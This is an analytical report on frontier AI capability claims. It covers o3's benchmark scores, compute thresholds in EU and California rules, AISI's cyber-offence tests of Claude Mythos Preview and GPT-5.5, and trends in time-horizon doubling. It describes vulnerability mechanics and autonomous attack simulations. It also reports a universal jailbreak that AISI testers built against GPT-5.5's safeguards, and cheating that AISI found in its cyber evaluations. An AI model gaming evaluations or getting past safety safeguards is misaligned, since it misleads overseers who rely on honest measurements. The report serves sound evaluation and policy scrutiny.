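On AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the version of o3 that OpenAI announced scored 96.7%, up from 83.3% for o1. o3's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, was 2727. GPT-4's had been 392, which put it below the 5th percentile of competitors.

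Bengio wrote that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought the result on the puzzle test was out of reach. He took the scores as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. But he noted that there was no public information on how o3 performed on real work, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new risks. This was a reasonable way to treat a company's results for a model that almost nobody outside the company could use.

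ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the puzzles, went further and called the result a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It noted that OpenAI's models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%. That comparison exaggerates how much of the break was due to o3, because it ends with GPT-4o and leaves out the reasoning models between GPT-4o and o3. An early version of o1 had scored 13%, and the full version up to 32%. The trend had therefore broken before o3, though o3 more than doubled the previous best score.

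### What the released model could do

o3's two December scores on the puzzles came from different amounts of computation. It scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle, using about 335,000 tokens per puzzle at an estimated cost of $26. It scored 87.5% with 1,024 attempts, using 57 million tokens per puzzle at a cost of $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. OpenAI had also trained the model on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the training had helped.

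The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available for each answer. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores of 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard because the answers that came back first tended to be for easier puzzles. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, o3 scored below 3% at the low and medium settings.

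The released model also did much worse on FrontierMath. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reported that Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the test, measured about 10%. OpenAI had said in December that it used "aggressive test-time compute settings" to score more than 25%, and its published results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, more computation or a different selection of problems.

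On SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the released model came within five points of the announced scores. Chance could explain these gaps, because the tests have only about 480 and 200 questions. The large drops were on the two tests where OpenAI is known to have used unusual amounts of computation in December.

FrontierMath had other weaknesses as evidence. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the benchmark's problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only after the o3 announcement. The result was therefore less independent than it looked, though this doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so scores from before and after that date are not directly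 comparable.

OpenAI used the phrase "step change" before the officials did. When it released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in April, OpenAI (2025) described them as "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities", partly because they were its first reasoning models that could use all of ChatGPT's tools, such as web search. In the same announcement, OpenAI placed both models below its "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyber security and AI self-improvement, so it evidently didn't think that a step change in usefulness had to mean a step change in danger.

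Bengio's main conclusion has held up better than some of the scores behind it. By October 2025, the best models were answering about 25% of FrontierMath questions, up from about 10% at the start of the year, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They had matched OpenAI's December figure within ten months. AISI's hacking tests also show faster progress since late 2024. ARC Prize has since moved to a third version of its puzzles, on which it measured a score of 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, though with a particularly powerful set-up. Launch-day scores still need to be read with care, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI's score for Astra on that test had changed from 98.6% in a draft to 99.99% in the published announcement.

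### Why compute became a weaker signal

GPT-4 got most of its exam ability from its main training run, where it learned to predict text. Reasoning models also gain a great deal from a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. OpenAI used about ten times as much computation at that stage for o3 as it had before.

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning can leave the total computation that regulators count almost unchanged. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations in the main run and 10^23 in reinforcement learning. If it then does ten times as much reinforcement learning on the same base model, the total rises by 11%, from 8.1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24, and stays below the EU threshold. The new model may still be far better at mathematics and programming. This problem shrinks as companies scale up further,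 because another tenfold increase would bring the total to 1.8 × 10^25, well above the threshold.

The computation a model uses to answer is a more lasting problem, because a training threshold doesn't count it. o3 gained almost 12 points on the ARC puzzles by using 172 times as much computation per puzzle, with no further training. A customer or attacker with enough money can therefore get more out of a model than its developer's reported training compute suggests.

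By October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) had concluded that recent gains came mainly from new training techniques and more computation per answer, not from larger models. It was the first of two short updates issued that autumn because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. It put the best systems at over 60% on a set of software engineering problems, but the figure passed 70% between the completion of the text and its release, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), came out in February 2026 and narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

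### What counts as a new model in 2026

The EU still uses compute, both to identify the most capable models and to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new model, with the legal duties that brings, if it makes a "significant change" to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other, as Freshfields explains.

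This presumption would miss many of the gains in reasoning models. In the example above, the larger round of reinforcement learning takes 10^24 operations, an eighth of the main run. If another company did that work, it would fall well short of the one-third threshold, however much the model improved. The Commission expected few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can still judge individual cases by the change in capabilities, but this requires measuring the change.

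The one-third test applies to outside companies. Under the guidelines, a model that its own developer trains further generally counts as the same model, so the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested would count as one model, despite their different results.

The enforcement timetable was slow by the standards of the field. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Models on the market before August 2025, including GPT-4 and o3, have until August 2027 to comply.

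A California law that took effect in January 2026 brought back the threshold of 10^26 operations. It explicitly counts reinforcement learning and other later training towards the total. Large developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. California's threshold, like the EU's, leaves out the computation a model uses to answer.

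## Claude Mythos Preview and the first completed attack simulation, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The company chose to restrict the model because of what it could do in Anthropic's own tests, not because it crossed a regulator's compute threshold. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

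### What Anthropic announced

*Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why Anthropic limited access. The company believed that Mythos could beat all but the most skilled people at finding vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and writing exploits (the code that uses them). It expected other developers to have similar models soon. If the makers of important software got the model first, they could fix their flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million of free use. It hoped to release models of this kind widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

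Most of the evidence came from Anthropic's own searches. The company said that within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple method in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked the model to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then worked on different files, and a final copy screened the reports.

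Outsiders later used two of the published bugs to test other models. The simpler bug is in the FreeBSD operating system. As Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* explains, one function copies up to 400 bytes from the network into a space that holds 96, so an attacker can overwrite the memory next to it.

The bug in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, is 27 years old and much subtler. When some data goes missing, the receiving computer reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked the end of each reported stretch but not its start. A second error crashed the machine if a single report both closed the only gap and opened a new one. To do both, the stretch would have to start below the gap and also above everything received so far, which should have been impossible. But the positions are 32-bit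 numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a false start about 2^31 places away met both conditions. A model has to connect the missing check, the second error and the wraparound to understand the bug. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

The gap between Mythos and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was widest in writing exploits. Opus had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. They also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash in each from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control over what the program does next. Opus got no higher than level 3, which it reached once, while Mythos reached level 5 on ten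 fully patched targets. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to write exploits and attributed the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently.

Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some vulnerabilities, it published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents it promised to release later. A hash can prove that Anthropic had a document in April, but not that the bug it describes is serious.

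### Ten attempts at a company network

AISI had early access to Mythos and ran its own tests. The model succeeded on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, averaged over five runs with up to 50 million tokens each. Scores had risen a long way since a model first succeeded at that level in April 2025, but Mythos crossed no new threshold on these tasks, and AISI called the result "continued improvement". By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had outscored Mythos on a range of these tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

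AISI used the stronger phrase "significant improvement" only for the long simulated attacks. NIST, the American standards agency that CAISI belongs to, describes the simulated company network in "The Last Ones" as having about 20 machines in four separate sections. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

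Those two measures give very different impressions of the jump. Mythos averaged six more steps than its predecessor, a large but not astonishing gain, yet it was also the first model to complete the simulation. Most of the gain in the average came from the three completed runs. If those reached step 32 and all ten runs averaged 22, the seven failures must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus managed.

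Three completions are also a small number. Opus finished none of its ten attempts with the same budget of 100 million tokens. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, there would still have been about a one-in-ten chance that all three completions came from Mythos. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, given Mythos's higher average and Anthropic's exploit results, but Mythos's true completion rate could be between roughly 7% and 65%. More tokens might also have helped the older models. In separate work, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate, and Mythos was still improving at the limit. Because the task has 32 steps, a fairly small gain in reliability may also be enough to produce a first completion.

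AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates operational technology, the equipment that controls industrial machinery. Mythos completed it only at the later checkpoint. Its earlier failure is weak evidence that industrial sites were safe from Mythos, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range.

AISI concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once someone had given it access to the network and told it to attack. AISI's ranges have no defenders, so it wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. It planned to build ranges with monitoring and live incident response, partly because undefended ones would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the best models from one another.

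### How the finding travelled

The ministers and regulators who passed on AISI's result each described the size of the jump differently.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber", according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. He also said it was the first to complete AISI's cyber range in full, and later clarified that he meant a range simulating a corporate network. AISI had a second range, which Mythos had failed.

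On 15 April, the technology secretary and the security minister wrote an open letter to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) described Mythos as "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model AISI had assessed before, and included an estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level and rehearse their response to a serious incident. They also asked them to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government scheme covering basics such as software updates and passwords, and to sign up for the NCSC's free warnings of possible attacks.

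Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, told them that AISI had found the model "incrementally more capable in terms of exploitation of vulnerabilities". AISI's published evaluation does not contain the word "incrementally". In her next sentence she called the result "a clear escalation in capability", so she may have meant that the model continued a rising trend, not that the gain was small. She expected the operators to assess the risk from frontier models and follow the NCSC's advice.

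| Who | Description | How well AISI's April results support it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | "a step up over previous frontier models" | Well, on both kinds of test |
| Narayan | "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" | Well, as a ranking, but it gives no idea of the size of the lead |
| Kendall and Jarvis | "substantially more capable at cyber offence" | Well for long attacks, less clearly for isolated tasks |
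| Black | "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities | Fits the isolated tasks, but not the first completed attack |

"Substantially" fairly describes the results on "The Last Ones", but "incrementally" is hard to defend, especially for exploiting vulnerabilities, where Anthropic had reported its biggest gain.

The ministers' letter is weaker on context. Kendall and Jarvis did not mention that the simulated network had no defenders, which a company with a good security team would want to know. They also wrote that AI was starting to do work that used to need rare expertise, but AISI had not tested whether an unskilled criminal could use Mythos for such work. The closest evidence was Anthropic's own account of engineers with no security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

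The ministers' advice fits the evidence better than their description of the threat does. They told companies to take the same precautions they would take against ordinary attacks. Those precautions are most useful to companies with weak defences, and AISI had shown that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks.

Journalists overstated both the model's capabilities and its limits. Computing put "unprecedented" in its headline. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks", but AISI had not tested it on a hardened network.

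### Whether the alarm was marketing

When a company says its product is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises how capable the product is. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had his code scanned with Mythos and expected a long list of problems, but his post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports just one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), quotes him calling the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt".

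The security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a more measured complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They wrote that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 vulnerabilities, but it had not reported how often the model flagged code that was fine. If a model raises many false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through its reports. Schneier and Lie also objected that a private company was deciding alone whose systems to protect first. But they thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly and took its decision to hold the model back as "evidence of seriousness". Simon Willison, an independent developer, also took the company's side on launch day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*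 (2026).

AISI does not sell the model, so its tests answer part of the marketing objection. However, it tested Mythos on systems it had built for the purpose, and did not check Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in real software. The public argument was mainly about that claim and whether older or smaller models could have found the same flaws.

Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, argued that they could. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, explained its context and showed it to eight small or cheap models. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one of the eight worked out the whole chain for the OpenBSD bug. Fort said he had not shown that these models could find the flaws unaided in a large codebase or build working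 attacks from them.

Fort's prompts also helped the models. As the penetration tester's essay points out, the OpenBSD prompt told them to consider what happens when sequence numbers wrap around, which is the hardest part of the bug. When a critic suggested trying the corrected FreeBSD code, Fort ran six of the models on it three times each. Only one recognized in all three runs that the flaw was gone. Three reported a vulnerability in every run, so their success on the faulty version is weak evidence that they can tell vulnerable code from fixed code.

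Semgrep, another security company, withheld the hints. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five existing models the whole file containing each flaw, eight times per model, and none identified either flaw fully and correctly. Vidoc Security, also a vendor, got much better results from two older public models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had the model divide the file into pieces, then gave each piece to a separate copy of the model. Both companies tested Opus 4.6, so its results can be compared directly.

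| What Opus 4.6 was given | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file (Semgrep) | Right function in 7 of 8 tries, but never as its first answer | Missed in all 8 tries |
| The file in pieces, one per copy (Vidoc Security) | Found in 3 of 3 tries | Found in 3 of 3 tries |
| Only the faulty function (Semgrep) | Found in 8 of 8 tries | At least two of its three parts in 8 of 8 tries, all three in 1 |

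The two companies graded answers differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the same model went from missing the OpenBSD bug every time to finding it every time, apparently because it looked at less code at once. Much of what Anthropic presented as the model's skill may therefore be available to anyone with a better scaffold. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that a researcher got a similar result using commercial models with a specialized workflow.

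These replications still had an advantage over Mythos. Vidoc Security knew which files contained the flaws. Its copies looked at 42 pieces of the FreeBSD file, and it published no count of false alarms from the other 41. It got only partial results on two more of Anthropic's examples and did not attempt the full FreeBSD attack. AISLE later addressed the charge that it had pointed its models at the answer. Its *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that used small models to search a whole codebase and repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw. The penetration tester notes that AISLE made no such claim for the OpenBSD bug.

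Semgrep's test is not conclusive in the other direction either. A model that finds a bug one time in ten will miss it in all eight tries about 43% of the time, and Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs. A cheap model that rarely succeeds could still be worth running many times if someone can tell its real findings from the false ones.

Nearly everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security all benefit if customers believe that the tools around a model matter more than the model itself. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Schneier apparently advises AISLE, whose research he has cited against Anthropic. These interests don't make the experiments wrong, and Semgrep's result went against AISLE's even though the two companies have similar interests.

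### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two skills as one. Epoch AI separated them in its June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. Mythos scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. So the model was a break from the trend in exploit development, as well as a large gain.

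Harder tests released after the launch support this. ExploitBench uses 41 old flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and its top grade requires an exploit that lets the attacker run any code. Mythos earned that grade on 21 of the flaws, according to Anthropic's May post *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Only one other model on the scoreboard had earned it, on two flaws and with a proprietary scaffold. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in several kinds of software, Mythos built working exploits for 157 and Opus 4.6 for 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the academics behind ExploitBench checked its results and transcripts. In the May post, Anthropic called the model's exploit-writing "a step-change over previous frontier models", and the phrase is justified for that skill.

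The evidence is much less clear for finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that spending on finding flaws rose sharply at the same time, partly because of Anthropic's $100 million in credits, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Results also differ widely between projects. Firefox's developers credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April, while in curl it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already checked curl's code, and curl does far less than a browser, so there was probably less left to find.

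A later test by Semgrep covered one common type of web flaw, in which users can reach other people's data by changing an identifier. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th out of 17 set-ups for the share of known flaws it found, though it did well at avoiding false alarms. The ranking is only rough, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method from the others and had it look for many types of flaw at once. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general leap in finding vulnerabilities.

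The sceptics were therefore right that Anthropic had not shown a large jump in finding flaws, but the announcement was not all hype. The exploits matter more to the decision to restrict access, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can fix a flaw without one. Fort himself acknowledged that Mythos might stand out at building exploits. It had taken over a FreeBSD machine by splitting its attack across 15 network requests. None of Fort's eight models came up with that solution, although several proposed others that nobody tested.

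The restriction gave defenders less time than Anthropic had probably hoped. Within the month, GPT-5.5, which was on general release, had finished "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts, by Axios' count. But it was well behind the April version of Mythos at writing exploits, so defenders kept more of their head start there than the attack simulation alone would suggest.

Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. British officials therefore had no pre-release test of their own to compare with the company's claims about that model. In October, Anthropic extended access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks on security work, to professionals who pass its checks.

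## The cyber trend that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded

The April tests showed that Mythos was better at hacking than earlier models, but not whether it was better than anyone should have expected by that date. Judging that requires an expected rate of progress, which AISI published in May 2026, in the article that used "step-change" to mean a trend break. The institute had already revised its estimate of the rate once, in February, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised estimate too.

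### From hacking tasks to a doubling time

AISI starts with each model's success rates, under its cap of 2.5 million tokens, on hacking tasks that take experts different lengths of time. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and a curve fitted to the results gives the horizon. METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons for software work, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. AISI used a version of the same curve in later work. One way to write it is

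P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, P(t) is the chance of success, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls. Solving for P = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/b).

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If b were 1, the model would succeed at half of the tasks lasting 64 minutes and a fifth of those lasting a little over four hours. An attacker who can try many times may accept a one-in-five success rate, so tasks well beyond the 80% horizon can still be within reach.

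The percentage also averages over very different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To turn horizons into a rate of progress, AISI takes the most capable models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

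H(m) = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, m is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. At the earlier rate, the horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the later rate about 5.9-fold.

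| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A 16-minute horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (November estimate) | 2.8 times | 45 minutes |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times | 84 minutes |
| 4.7 months (February estimate) | 5.9 times | 94 minutes |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times | 122 minutes |

A horizon of 16 minutes would take over three years to reach eight hours at the November rate, and just under two years at the February rate.

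The rows for 4.1 and 5.0 months come from a check on the February estimate. AISI had only a few models to fit, so one unusual model could have produced the faster trend. AISI recalculated the doubling time with each model left out in turn, and it stayed between those two figures. This is good evidence that no single model was responsible, but it can't rule out a problem that affects all the models, such as tasks that happen to suit recent training methods.

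It is less clear that progress sped up between November and February. AISI's article gives a starting date for the February figure but not for the November one. If the November figure also covered earlier years, part of the change came from leaving out those years, when progress was slower.

### Two models above the line

Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, about six months before Mythos, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling that every 4.7 months gives a horizon of about 40 minutes in April 2026, and doubling it every 4.1 months gives about 46 minutes. These estimates are rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on AISI's line. But the tasks AISI saw the new models complete were far longer. Mythos solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt and within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth on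 every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

AISI had published a separate evaluation of GPT-5.5 around the end of April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the results on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which come from a suite of 95 tasks at four difficulty levels.

| Model | Success on expert-level tasks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
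| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos is within the margin of error. AISI had reported 73% for Mythos earlier in April, so its two published figures for Mythos differ by more than the gap between the two models. GPT-5.5's 19-point gain over GPT-5.4, OpenAI's previous model, is much harder to dismiss as noise. On practitioner tasks, the next difficulty level down, GPT-5.5 scored 99%, which left almost no room to measure further improvement.

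On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 completed an average of about 22 of the 32 steps, similar to the version of Mythos that AISI tested in April. AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts, but changed this to three of ten in its May article without explaining why. GPT-5.5 did not finish "Cooling Tower", the industrial range. Like Mythos, it got stuck in the office-computing part.

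According to The Decoder, AISI concluded, as Anthropic had, that hacking skill was emerging as a by-product of general progress. GPT-5.5 supports this conclusion. A second company had reached about the same level within a month, which would have been unlikely if Mythos had been a fluke of one company's training.

Unlike Mythos, GPT-5.5 was already available to the public, so its safeguards mattered more. AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI could not confirm how well the final version worked because the version it received had a configuration problem.

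### The later Mythos checkpoint

AISI received the stronger checkpoint of Mythos Preview only after its April report. That checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in six out of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three.

Yet Epoch AI identifies this version as the one that Anthropic's partners had from 7 April, the day of the announcement, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also reports that the partners received it. AISI's April evaluation, and the letters from ministers and Ofcom that relied on it, therefore described a weaker model than the one that partners such as Apple and Google could already use. The jump that AISI reported in May was new to the British government, but the partners already had the model that produced it.

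The mix-up also confused the public argument about whether GPT-5.5 had caught up. Epoch AI found that the early version of Mythos was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the April version was much better at writing exploits. Some people who disagreed about "Mythos" were therefore citing tests of different models. METR's chart adds to the confusion because its only Mythos horizon is for the early version.

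Anyone who plots progress by release date has to decide which version of a model to plot. If a company improves a model for three months under one name, a single point will show either too little progress or too sudden a jump.

### Why nobody can measure the size of the jump

AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours. When a model solves every long task, the test is saturated. The fitted curve then has no failures at that end to bring it down, so the 80% point could be almost anywhere beyond 12 hours.

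A perfect score reveals little, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose each of the six long tasks takes 12 hours, success falls off with b = 1 in the formula above, and a model either can or can't do each task.

| True 80% horizon | Chance of solving one 12-hour task | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 50% | 2% |
| 12 hours | 80% | 26% |
| 48 hours | 94% | 70% |
| 240 hours | 99% | 93% |

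A perfect score is good evidence against a horizon of three hours, but it would not be very surprising from a model with a horizon of either 12 or 240 hours. Those two horizons are more than four doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at the February rate. Running the same six tasks again would not distinguish the two models, because the extra runs would give no information about tasks outside the set.

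AISI's error bars have the same limitation. AISI recalculated each horizon 1,000 times from random samples of its own tasks and runs, and published the spread. Since Mythos never failed a long task, no sample could contain such a failure, and the upper ends of the bars for Mythos and GPT-5.5 are very high.

The lengths of the six long tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has only a few human timings for them and other experts might be faster or slower. If the tasks were really half as long, a horizon in that range would be about half as long too. Any exact figure for Mythos is therefore meaningless, but the break from the trend would remain, since even a four-hour task is far longer than the roughly 40 minutes the trend predicted.

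Cheating is another possible source of error. In July, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR looks for it with software and human reviewers, who can re-score a run. AISI's May article doesn't mention any such correction, so some of the successes may not be genuine. However, it would take a lot of cheating to explain perfect scores on six tasks.

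The evidence therefore supports a trend break of unknown size. AISI declined to say whether it was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, which was right in May. After an isolated break, later models would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, while on a faster trend they would move further and further from the old line. Results from two models released within a month of each other can show that the level has risen but not the rate of progress afterwards, and in this case AISI could not measure even the new level.

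### A different budget gives a different trend

In July AISI published a follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, which showed that the doubling time depends on the token budget. It found that models need more tokens for tasks that take humans longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. In the fitted relationship, doubling a task's length raises the tokens needed by about 60% to 100%.

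A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. GPT-5.5's one incomplete record among the six long tasks came from the cap, not from a lack of skill. Models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow hacking tasks only when the budget was at least 10 million tokens, and no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million. A horizon measured under a cap depends partly on how many tokens a model uses. If two models can solve the same tasks but one needs half as many tokens, that model will probably get the longer horizon.

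Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. At the frontier, AISI estimated a horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task AISI described in May, so it probably relies on extrapolating beyond the data. The two-hour figure is surprisingly low for a frontier that included GPT-5.5, given that model's record on tasks of eight hours or more. The July estimates came from a penalized fit, which limits extreme values, and a model that fails some shorter tasks can have a modest 80% horizon despite solving nearly all the long ones. Even so, the two articles together suggest that readers should put little weight on the level of any single horizon.

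For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Even 91 days is much shorter than the February estimate of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, which also used the 2.5-million-token cap.

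This only partly answers the question that AISI left open in May. A line fitted to one year of models will be steep if that year includes a large jump, whether or not progress continues at that pace. Extrapolating such rates also gives an extremely wide range of predictions. Over a year, a doubling time of 91 days means growth of about 16 times, and one of 40 days means over 500 times. Progress was also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

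*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also concludes that fixed budgets may miss progress in newer models. Its experiments used budgets 10 to 1,000 times the published defaults and allowed unlimited answer submissions. Unlimited submissions seem reasonable for hacking, where an attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit has worked.

Models given the same number of tokens can also differ in cost. The security company XBOW tested Mythos and found it unusually precise for the number of tokens it used, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic had said that Mythos could cost five times as much as its Opus models, and XBOW found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results at a lower cost. Measuring horizons at equal cost might rank the two models differently from measuring them at equal tokens, and a criminal with a fixed budget would care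 more about cost.

### What ministers told businesses

The trend became public before AISI published the February estimate. In their open letter of 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI assessed that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. AISI's article explaining the measurement came out in May, so for several weeks the business leaders who received the letter could not check what was doubling.

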